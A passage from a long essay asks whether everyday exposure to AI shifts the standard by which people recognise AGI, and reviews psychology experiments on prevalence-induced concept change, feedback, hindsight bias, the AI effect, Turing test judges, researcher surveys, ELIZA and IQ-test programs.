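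Study 5 analysed only 22 people, and it was about colour. But the other studies support its result more than they first appear to, because in a yes-or-no task one answer becomes rarer as the other becomes more common. As harmless faces became more common in Study 6, students called fewer of the doubtful ones harmless. Students in Study 7 likewise accepted fewer doubtful proposals as acceptable ones became more common. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports similar results for body size from research at McGill University, in which an abundance of thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for women.

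The experiments also put a limit on step 2. People compared each dot with the others, but in every experiment their answers still closely followed its actual colour. The shift appeared in the middle of the spectrum, where the colour was ambiguous. By analogy, exposure to AI should change verdicts on borderline systems such as o3 or the theorem-prover that can't run a shop. The experiments give no reason to expect that people will ever judge something as simple as a thermostat to be AGI.

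### Explanations of the shift

Psychologists disagree about what causes this effect, and how long it should last depends on which explanation is right. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model by Robert Wilson in which the shift comes from the order of the dots. In this model, the chance that a person calls a dot blue depends on the dot itself, a general leaning towards one answer, and the fading influence of earlier dots and answers. Earlier dots push the judgement away from their own colour, so an ambiguous dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones, while earlier answers have the opposite effect because people tend to repeat them. When blue dots become rare, nearly all the recent dots are purple, so the push towards "blue" grows.

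On this account, a person's idea of blue may not have changed lastingly and might recover after a short rest. That would weaken the analogy with AI if people used AI systems only in short bursts. But someone who uses a chatbot every day never gets that rest, and the people judging whether a system is AGI would still be in the middle of that exposure.

Devine and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of 60 younger adults and 60 older adults averaging about 70 years old. The older adults' judgements shifted less, both with dots and with research proposals. In the model, their habit of repeating earlier answers partly explained this. So two people with the same exposure may end up with different standards.

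Parducci's theory offers another explanation. When blue dots become rarer, an ambiguous dot ranks higher in blueness among the dots shown. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe a test of this by Levari in 2022. He made blue dots rarer but also widened the range of blues, so that the ambiguous dots kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. This doesn't show that people have a fixed standard, because Levari had cancelled one change in the surroundings with another. Progress in AI makes capable systems more common and also extends the top of the range, but these changes don't cancel each other. In the invented example, both lowered the judgement of the system scoring 60.

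Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the colour shift in two experiments. Both range-frequency theory and a rival model, in which people keep adjusting the cut-off between two answers, could predict the shift's size and timing. Mühlbauer also asked people to judge how similar colours were, without naming them. The mixture of colours changed these judgements too, which is some evidence that the shift affects more than the use of the word "blue".

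Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They point out that studies of body size found it in judgements of women's bodies, but not when thin men's bodies became more common. This suggests that judgements depend on what people have learned from their culture as well as what they have just seen. They also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, and tested it on a sequence in which one category had become rare. The network erred in the opposite direction from Levari's students, recognising only 61% of the rare items and putting the rest in the common category.

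The network result is weaker evidence than the studies of bodies. The network learned from examples labelled with the correct answers, which would bias it towards the common category, while Levari's students never learned whether they were right. Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that feedback can produce the opposite effect in people too, and that other networks might behave differently. The finding about men's bodies is a bigger problem for applying the result to AGI, since people's ideas about intelligence also come from schools, films and exams.

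### The role of feedback

For decades before Levari's studies, researchers had found that people are more likely to miss things they are looking for when those things are rare. Airport screeners overlook more of the weapons when few bags contain any, and radiologists do the same with tumours. This seems to be the opposite of what Levari's students did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the difference could come from whether people learn of their mistakes.

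An online repeat of Levari's dot experiment had 51 people in the analysis, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as Levari's students had, and fewer when they did get it. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first didn't expand the concept when they later did the version without it.

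Lyu and colleagues suggest that people in the two versions pay attention to different things. A person who gets no feedback notices that she is pressing "not blue" much more often than before, so she may suspect that she has become too strict, and relax. A person who gets feedback notices that most of her mistakes now are purple dots she called blue, because there are so many purple dots, and she becomes stricter.

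The same reasoning should apply in reverse when the thing being judged becomes more common, although these experiments did not test that. As capable systems became more common, people who got feedback would find that most of their mistakes were failures to recognise one, and they would lower their standard. Without feedback they would raise it, as in Study 5. The way exposure changes judgements of AGI should therefore depend on whether people get feedback.

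People get plenty of feedback about an AI's particular abilities. A programmer who predicts that a chatbot can't find the bug in her code will know within minutes whether she was right. But the result won't show whether she is right if she calls the chatbot AGI. Other people may disagree with her, as Marcus disagreed with Cowen about o3, but their standards also depend on experience.

Lyu and colleagues could give feedback about blue only because they had already divided the spectrum in the middle, a division they call arbitrary. Without feedback, people drew the line in different places, and feedback made their answers much more alike. Feedback about AGI would also require someone to draw the line first, which the "I'll know it when I see it" standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

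Feedback would also be useful for the part of the judgement that people dispute, which is where AGI begins. Cowen and Marcus disagreed about this, though they could probably have agreed on which of two models was more capable. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 people in which feedback reduced bias in their answers but did not make them better at telling the stimuli apart.

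The shift without feedback is less reliable than the shift with it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 professionals who worked with blood samples to identify blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When these cells became rarer, both groups grew stricter if they had feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of pictures of skin lesions, found that the concept expanded slightly without feedback, but this was not statistically significant either. By contrast, in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had 98 people search for a letter T among Ls without feedback, and when Ts were rare, they reported more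 Ts that were not there.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from earlier work that Levari's effect is robust when people have no feedback, do not know how common the thing is, and have no clear standard for what counts. Experts sometimes disagree about whether a cell is abnormal, but that question has a fairly clear answer, while the question of whether a colour is blue does not. Judgements of AGI, like those of colour, lack a clear standard, and they also meet the other two conditions, so they are the kind of judgement in which the effect has been strongest.

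Confidence may make people's judgements less likely to shift. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger asked 81 people to sort rounded and spiky cartoon characters and rate their confidence. People who were more confident before one type became rare were less likely to mislabel characters as that type afterwards. The study did not manipulate confidence, so something else about those people may explain the result. If confidence does make judgements more stable, commentators who have argued about AGI for twenty years may shift less than people who have never thought about it, whether or not their original standard was sound.

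### Remembering an earlier standard

Memory is a poor guide to what someone would have said about a system ten years ago, so even a careful observer may struggle to undo the shift. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given and to say which events had happened. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reported that the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias.

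Fischhoff and Beyth studied memories of predictions. A standard for AGI is not quite a prediction, but the two are easily confused. Someone who said in 2015 that no machine would write a decent essay without general intelligence was stating a standard, and was probably also predicting that such a machine was far off. Now that chatbots write decent essays, she may sincerely remember having expected this and having always asked for more than an essay, and so feel that her standard never moved.

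Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the error only because they had the original answers on paper. Newell and Good published their views, so we can likewise say that they expected too much of chess. We have no such record against which to check Altman's guess about GPT-4. A person who writes down her idea of AGI now, preferably with examples of systems that would and would not count, may still change her standard, but she will be able to see that it has changed.

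### Unusual weather

The experiments with dots lasted about an hour, whereas people get used to AI over years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Frances Moore and colleagues, PNAS, 2019) covers a period closer to that. It used more than two billion US Twitter posts to measure how much people in different places talked about the weather. People posted more about it when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year, but they posted less as the same unusual temperatures came back year after year. The study estimated that people base their idea of normal weather mainly on what they experienced two to eight years earlier, so a lasting change stops being remarkable after roughly five years.

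These people were not in a laboratory, and nobody had asked them to judge anything. The result is therefore some evidence against the suspicion that shifts in judgement are a passing effect of staring at a screen. But it is less direct evidence about the recognition standard, because posts measure surprise and the standard depends on verdicts. A person who no longer posts about a hot February might still agree, if asked, that it was unusually hot. Similarly, an observer might be bored by a system but still willing to call it AGI.

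Moore and colleagues also analysed the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures went on making them more negative even after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. If people get used to AI in the same way, their excitement about a new system will be a bad guide to how much it changes their work. Sun's forecast that the world will look much the same on the day after somebody declares AGI could be right even if the world had changed greatly over the preceding five years.

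### From dots and weather to AGI

AGI can't be measured on a single scale the way blueness and temperature can. The prover from the grocery example ranks near the top in mathematics and near the bottom in shopkeeping, and nobody can use range-frequency theory to rank it overall without first deciding how much each ability counts. Exposure to AI might change that decision too, since people who have seen many machines prove theorems may come to care more about shopkeeping. None of these experiments could have detected such a change, because the experimenters chose which dimension their subjects judged.

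The closest match is Study 7, because a research proposal can be dishonest, painful or disgusting, and the students had to weigh these qualities against one another. The effect still appeared. It also appeared in an experiment on what people count as mental illness, another concept with many aspects, but *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* describes the effects as small. The shift may not be as large for AGI as it was for dots.

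Another difference is that everyone in Levari's studies had seen plenty of blue things before, whereas no one has met a system that everyone accepts as AGI. We therefore can't say that examples of AGI have become more common, only that fluent and capable systems have. If people think of AGI as whatever is far enough ahead of ordinary machines, the comparison with Study 5 holds, because ordinary machines have improved. If they have a definite criterion in mind, such as running a shop at a profit for a year, there is less reason to expect their judgement to shift, but then they are not using the recognition standard.

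Psychological research therefore provides good support for step 2 and moderate support for the general part of step 3. People judge things partly by comparison. Recent experience can move the line they draw between yes and no, even when they know this can happen and have money at stake. Without feedback, the line tends to move in the direction that would make people stricter about AI.

These findings don't provide a correction like the one surveyors made for their steel tapes. An hour of looking at dots can't show how much stricter people become with each year of using chatbots. The size of the shift also varied with people's age, their confidence and whether they could win ten dollars, so a correction that worked for one group might well be wrong for another.

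## What contact with AI does to ideas of intelligence

Step 3 of the argument is that contact with AI in particular changes the standard by which people judge it. Computer scientists have believed something like this for half a century, based mostly on anecdotes. More recently, psychologists have run experiments on people who had just read about AI or watched a machine at work.

### Chess and the AI effect

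Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics would say "that's not thinking". Larry Tesler, a computer scientist best known for cut, copy and paste, defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

Most people know Tesler's line in another version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also in 1979. Tesler later said this was a misquotation. The popular version is about the label "AI", and it explains why people no longer call a route planner AI. Step 3 depends on Tesler's own version, which is about what people take intelligence to be.

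Neither remark is strong evidence. The critics who said that checkers wasn't thinking may never have thought it was. The AI effect, as *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes it, involves a change of mind, so to show it we need dated statements from the same person before and after. Newell had high hopes for chess in 1958, but he died in 1992, five years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so he left no statement from after the match.

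Hofstadter changed his mind about whether playing chess well requires general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that any program able to beat every human player at chess would do more than play chess. He thought it would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the *New York Times*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said that a chess player could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

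After Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue didn't think about chess was like saying an airplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men disagreed even though both knew a good deal about computers and had seen the same machine.

Kasparov changed his mind about Deep Blue's intelligence. He wrote in *Time* in March 1996 that during his first game against it he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence. Deep Blue had given up a pawn for an advantage he didn't believe a computer could detect. He found out afterwards that it had simply calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back six moves later. By 2010 he was comparing its intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

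Alan Turing described this kind of change in a 1948 report, in a section called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* quotes his remark that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict. If Turing was right, learning how Deep Blue chose its moves changed Kasparov's mind more than playing against it did. People often use AI without learning how it works, so daily use of a chatbot may not have the effect that the explanation had on Kasparov.

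Hofstadter and Kasparov both became harder to impress. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that people may revise a test because they now understand intelligence better, so becoming harder to impress isn't necessarily a mistake. Hofstadter, the best-documented example of the AI effect, has since also moved in the opposite direction. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was clueless. A year later he told an interviewer that newer systems had made some of his core beliefs collapse and that AI might soon leave human beings far behind. Writers tend to collect dramatic changes of mind like these, and we hear less about the people who thought in 1979 that chess programs were clever calculators and still think so.

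### Reading about AI and about trees

In five studies published in 2023, with 5,111 participants, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people who felt that AI threatened human uniqueness would change their idea of what makes someone human. They had noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, the talk tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do.

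They began with a list of 20 human attributes, which Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, gives in full. Ten were things that AI could also do to some extent, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. To check the division, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. These people rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was much smaller for the shared attributes. (The list of shared attributes included "doing computations", so the ratings were perhaps not a very careful assessment of machines.)

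In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Further studies tested whether readers were instead reacting to any nonhuman thing with humanlike qualities, or had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effect kept appearing, and in one study telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

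Santoro and Monin named their result the AI effect, but it differs somewhat from what McCorduck and Tesler described. On McCorduck and Tesler's accounts, people should have downgraded logic and language once machines could use them. Santoro and Monin expected this too, but it didn't happen. Santoro told Simmons that people did not say logic was less central to human nature. People kept the old requirements and gave more weight to the ones machines did not yet meet.

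This could raise the standard for AGI, but only for some people. One observer might think that a machine has general intelligence when it has whatever is essential to a human mind. If reading about AI convinces her that humour and love are essential, she will require them of a machine too. Another observer might agree with her about human nature and still think that AGI needs only to do people's work. Nobody in these studies had to say what would count as AGI, or even as intelligence. The list of traits also included being spiritual, which most people presumably don't require of AGI.

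The participants had also only read about AI, in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these tools routinely would react the same way. Monin has said the effect is probably growing, because news about AI has become constant. People may equally well have got used to the news, as they got used to unusual weather, and no longer feel a need to defend human uniqueness.

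### Seeing a machine at work

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, came closer to studying use. They asked people to rate their own capacity to act and to feel, and how unique these capacities were to humans, before and after seeing a language model's responses. According to a summary with the same title by the developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung, the 133 participants, aged 40 on average, read scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions.

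Afterwards, people rated their own minds more highly but thought that acting and feeling were less uniquely human. This doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because something can be essential to human beings without being unique to them, like breathing. But this change may have the opposite effect on verdicts about machines, because a person who no longer thinks that only humans can feel has one less reason to refuse a machine the label "AGI". A 2023 preprint, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, also describes a shift in the machine's favour, as its title indicates.

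The evidence from Jacobs and colleagues is fairly weak. People who answer the same questions twice in one sitting may change their answers for other reasons, such as having had longer to think. Reading a few impressive responses is also very different from using a chatbot for a year and seeing it make mistakes.

Machines may also change how people see other people. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed participants a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. In their first study, with 195 people, those who had watched the dancing rated the robot as having more of a mind, at an average of 3.29 on a seven-point scale, against 2.81 for the parkour video. Those who had watched the dancing were also somewhat more willing to support treating employees badly, such as by replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule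 rooms.

Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation. When people see a machine as fairly humanlike, they group it with humans, and their picture of humans moves towards their picture of the machine. Because they still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, humans then seem less human to them. When a machine is too unlike us to be grouped this way, people contrast humans with it, and humans seem *more* human.

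The second study, with 451 people, tested both halves of this explanation. Everyone watched one of the two videos and read a description of the robot. For half of them, the description included an ability to see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Everyone then rated people in general on descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot", with higher scores meaning a less human view of people. When the robot was described as having only ordinary abilities, those who had seen it dance scored 3.32 and those who had seen it do parkour scored 2.99. With the extra senses, the order reversed, to 2.83 for dancing and 3.16 for parkour.

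These differences are modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Every participant saw a robot, so the study doesn't show how people would have answered without seeing one. The superhuman version had better eyesight but was no more intelligent, so a superhumanly intelligent machine might not produce the same contrast.

Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use human beings as a fixed standard. The range-frequency example, in which a person always scored 100, assumed that exposure to machines doesn't change how an observer sees people. If Kim and McGill are right, it may. An observer who has come to see people as shallower and more mechanical will think a machine has to do less to match them, while one who sees people as richer by contrast with machines will think it has to do more.

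The effect also seems to depend on the kind of machine. In a third study, Kim and McGill found that people's view of humans changed when a machine seemed to have social and emotional abilities, but not when it was only good at thinking. This suggests that a sympathetic chatbot might change its users' idea of humanity more than the theorem-prover that can't run a shop, which would have little effect.

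Exposure to AI can raise or lower people's standards. It may lead them to demand more of the qualities that machines still lack, or to regard those qualities as less exclusively human. It may also change their idea of the human they are comparing the machine with. The same person could easily undergo all of these changes within a week, and the experiments don't show which would affect their judgement most.

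### Judges in a Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed a test that relies on recognition. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited online. In each game, the judge talked to the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes and then had to say which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

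Four programs took part: ELIZA and the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1. ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that became famous because users credited it with understanding, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also had instructions to adopt the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang.

| Program | Share of games in which the judge picked it as the human |
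|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than the real people it was compared with.

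Judges who often used chatbots or knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting AI. Some characteristics predicted accuracy among the students or among the online group, but none did so in both. Jones and Bergen describe these analyses as exploratory, and the judges reported their own habits, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. But the result does not support the hope that people who spend a lot of time with AI become expert at recognising it.

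It is weaker evidence about step 3, because two judges could be equally good at detecting machines and still disagree about whether any machine is intelligent. The reasons judges gave for their choices are more useful. Many who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Nobody could have reasoned like this in 1966, when ELIZA was new and there were no polite chatbots to compare it with. The program had not changed, but people's idea of what a computer sounds like had, and this very limited program now seemed human to some of them.

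Judges also rarely tested what Turing would have regarded as intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human, and these judges tended to be right. Turing partly foresaw this in his 1950 paper, where an imaginary player asked to add two numbers pauses for about thirty seconds and then gets the sum wrong.

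Jones and Bergen suggest that people may no longer regard logic and arithmetic as signs of humanity, because computers have become so good at them. This sounds plausible and would fit Santoro and Monin's finding that people give more weight to distinctively human qualities after reading about AI. But we don't know what similar judges would have asked in 1950. Jones and Bergen's judges were also trying to identify the human, not measure intelligence. They could treat an inability to do long division as a sign of humanity and still think that long division requires intelligence.

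### What researchers count as intelligence

Researchers have more contact with AI than almost anyone. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 of them between November 2024 and January 2025, in fields that included language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy. Respondents selected from a list the criteria that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence". About 86% chose generalisation, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, and about 83% chose each of adaptability and reasoning. Only 23% thought intelligence required a body.

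29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. When asked to pick intelligent things from a list of animals and machines, respondents chose language models less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

Senior researchers chose much the same criteria for intelligence as their juniors, but about 77% of them said that current systems were not intelligent, while about 56% of students said that they were. The survey did not cover whether this was because the senior researchers had seen too many supposed breakthroughs or because the students had grown up with better machines, and the groups probably differ in many other ways.

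Expertise does not push opinion in one direction either. About 73% of respondents who gave their field as AI denied that the systems were intelligent, as did 86% of computational linguists. Turing might have expected this of people who know how the machines work. But respondents who were trying to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to say it already existed. They may have chosen this work because they were optimistic about it, or become optimistic through doing it, and some may have had a professional interest in the answer.

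Højer and colleagues offer one comparison over time. A 2022 survey found language researchers evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In the later survey, only about a third said that current systems lacked understanding. This apparent shift in the machines' favour is hard to interpret because the machines had improved a great deal in between and the surveys asked different questions. People who didn't tick "lacking" also may not have meant that the ability was there, since almost half didn't tick it for having a body, which ChatGPT doesn't have.

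The dates are also slight evidence against the crudest version of the AI effect, that experts reject a test only after a machine passes it. In the survey, 62% of respondents said that no adequate test of intelligence existed, and few accepted the Turing test as one. They answered before GPT-4.5 came out and passed the three-player version. However, an earlier model had already done well in an easier version with one conversation at a time, so the respondents had some warning.

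### The missing experiment

The most direct evidence on step 3 would come from asking the same people every year whether AGI already exists and how much they use AI, but surveys with both questions are hard to find. The closest is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed about 1,300 US adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both rounds. In the second round, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. But the survey had no question about AGI, and expecting a technology to have good effects is very different from thinking it intelligent. People who like AI are also more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI changed their opinions.

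No experiment seems to have directly tested whether exposure to AI raises people's standard for AGI, either. Such an experiment would need to keep the systems fixed while the observers changed. Researchers could record performances by real and imaginary systems, ranging from a thermostat to a machine that can do any job a person can, with many doubtful cases, such as the prover, in between. They would remove the systems' names, because a name reveals how old a system is. Participants would say whether each system was AGI, and why.

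The researchers would then randomly assign people to different kinds of contact with AI for several months. Some would use the strongest available system every day, while others would use a much weaker one or ordinary office software. To test Turing's idea, another group would learn how language models work without using them any more than before. At the end, everyone would judge the same performances again, along with new ones of similar difficulty in case they remembered their earlier answers. They would also try to recall their original answers, which would show whether people notice when their standard changes.

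If the group with the strongest system now rejected cases it had previously accepted, and the others did not, that would be good evidence that exposure raises people's standards. If it accepted more cases, that would suggest exposure lowers them. The participants' reasons would help show whether they had changed their criteria or were applying the old ones more strictly. With enough people, the researchers could also estimate how much the standards change in a month.

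Finding people without much exposure would be difficult but possible. About a fifth of the adults in the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said they had not used AI in the past month, but they tended to be more hostile to it, so their reactions might not be typical. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a while, much as economists paid people in 2018 to stay off Facebook for four weeks. That would show whether people's standards return to what they were before once they stop using AI, but it would not restore the standards they had in 2015, because they would still remember what they had seen chatbots do.

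## Changed standards as bias and as learning

If this experiment found that people who spent months with the strongest system became stricter about what they call AGI, that would support step 3 of the argument, but it wouldn't show that they had become worse judges. Saying that AI has "polluted" our judgement implies that we judged better before we met it. That may be true, but people who get to know AI systems also learn which impressive performances take general intelligence and which don't, and that ought to make them better judges.

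### A visitor from 1995

The argument that exposure to AI pollutes the judgement often rests on a thought experiment. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes asking a friend in 2025 when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence. The friend answered that it already had. He suggested that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike and perhaps superhuman, but that the standard shifts each time AI improves. The thought experiment also works with someone from 2010, when researchers were already using the term "AGI".

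A woman from 1995 who spent an hour with a current chatbot might call it AGI after it wrote her a poem, explained a tax form and found the mistake in a computer program. Many people today would disagree. Since the chatbot is the same, the difference must lie in the judges, and someone could conclude that we have moved the goalposts.

We can't bring her here, so we can only guess her verdict, as Altman guessed how people would once have seen GPT-4. Her verdict would also depend on how we explained "artificial general intelligence", which we would have to do because the earliest known use of the term is from 1997. If we said it meant a machine that thinks like a person, she might say yes within minutes, but she would probably ask to see it do a few jobs first if we said it meant a machine that can do any job a person can learn.

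But if she does call it AGI, either her standard differs from ours or we know something she doesn't. That is a reason to return to her verdict only if she is the better judge, and nothing in the story shows that she is. Someone from 1800 who heard a gramophone through a closed door would probably say there was a singer in the next room. We wouldn't, because we know about gramophones, and nobody thinks we have unfairly changed the standard for what counts as a singer.

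The visitor is at least impartial, since she owns no shares in an AI company, has never argued about AGI in public, and isn't afraid that a chatbot will take her job. But her impartiality would be a better reason to trust a standard she wrote down in 1995, before anyone knew which machines it would favour, than to trust what she says after an hour of being amazed. Béchard only partly agrees with his friend. He thinks that something is still missing from these machines, and that our understanding of intelligence has grown.

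### IQ tests

We can find out whether people today know something the visitor doesn't by looking at what happened to earlier proxies for intelligence. IQ tests are a better example than chess, the famous one, because psychologists had spent about a century refining the tests to measure intelligence in people.

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe a program of about 960 lines that they tried on twelve tests. It used keywords to identify each question's type, then applied a rule for that type. Given a series of numbers, it checked whether they rose by equal steps, kept doubling, or followed some other common pattern. Given the beginning of one word and the end of another, it searched a word list for letters that completed both.

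Those were almost the only types of question it could answer. For the others, such as picture puzzles, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for guessing, which is a quarter of a point when there are four options. They also had to retype most of the questions in a format it could read.

It averaged 96.27 on tests where the average person gets about 100. It scored above 100 on eight of the twelve, with a best score of 112.5 and worst scores of 59 and 60. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

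This program clearly didn't have general intelligence, because it could only answer IQ test questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) say in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that it was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester and was meant to show that ordinary IQ tests don't suit machines. The tests work on people because people's abilities tend to be correlated. A person who can continue a difficult series can nearly always hold a conversation and find her way home, so psychologists didn't need to test for those abilities. But a programmer can build a machine that gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

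José Hernández-Orallo had a personal reason to regret this result. In 1998 he had helped devise a test in which the difficulty of each series depended on the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. He had hoped the test would measure intelligence in machines as well as people. The little program scored slightly better on it than people did, which he and Dowe described as "a fatal torpedo" to the research plan. Hernández-Orallo gave up a test he had helped create, whereas critics who say that chess was never really thinking may be protecting human pride.

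### ELIZA

Conversation was another proxy. Turing based his 1950 test on it, and in the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method by describing a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only the first two words. Wanting to seem sympathetic, he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA likewise looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If it found no keyword, it might make an empty remark such as "Please go on."

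Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's observation that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His secretary knew it was a machine, because she had watched him work on it for months. But according to his accounts from 1967 and 1976, which the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) brings together, she asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it.

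Weizenbaum took such behaviour as a sign of delusion, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* says it made him question Turing's idea. The secretary is a doubtful example, though, because people also like to be alone when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. The users who couldn't believe that ELIZA was a machine are better evidence.

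Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that what a reader understands from a text depends partly on the reader, who "brings something of himself" to it. In conversations with ELIZA, all of the understanding came from the users.

In the introduction to his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum predicted that once he had explained the program, the observer would say to himself, "I could have written that", and move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He wrote that the paper's purpose was to cause this re-evaluation.

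"I could have written that" is a poor reason to stop calling a program intelligent, because people would still be intelligent even if scientists completely understood the brain. But Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA also contains a good reason, because it lets us predict where ELIZA will fail. For example, a user who types "I am" followed by a nonsense word will get a sympathetic question about the nonsense word. Some people say today's language models are "just statistics". That may be true, but it is a good reason to deny that the models are intelligent only if it helps us predict something they can't do.

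### The same concept with weaker evidence

Probability theory shows how people who stopped treating IQ tests as proof of intelligence in machines could have done so without changing their idea of intelligence.

Suppose that an observer thinks that one AI system in ten is general. She has a test that general systems pass 90% of the time. She believes that narrow systems hardly ever pass it, perhaps 1% of the time. If a system passes, the probability that it is general is

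(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91

Then she learns about programs like Sanghi and Dowe's and concludes that narrow systems pass half the time. The effect is easiest to see in a count of 1,000 systems, 100 general and 900 narrow.

| | If 1% of narrow systems pass | If 50% of narrow systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Narrow systems that pass | 9 | 450 |
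| Probability that a system that passes is general | 91% | 17% |

Her verdict on the same result has dropped from "almost certainly general" to "probably not". She still means the same thing by "general", but she has learned that the test is worse than she thought at telling the two kinds of system apart.

Bias could have brought her to the same figure. She would also arrive at 17% if she still believed that only 1% of narrow systems pass but had, without saying so, become far more reluctant to call anything general, and started from a probability of about 0.22% instead of 10%. So we can't tell from the change in her verdict whether she has learned something unless we also know her reasons.

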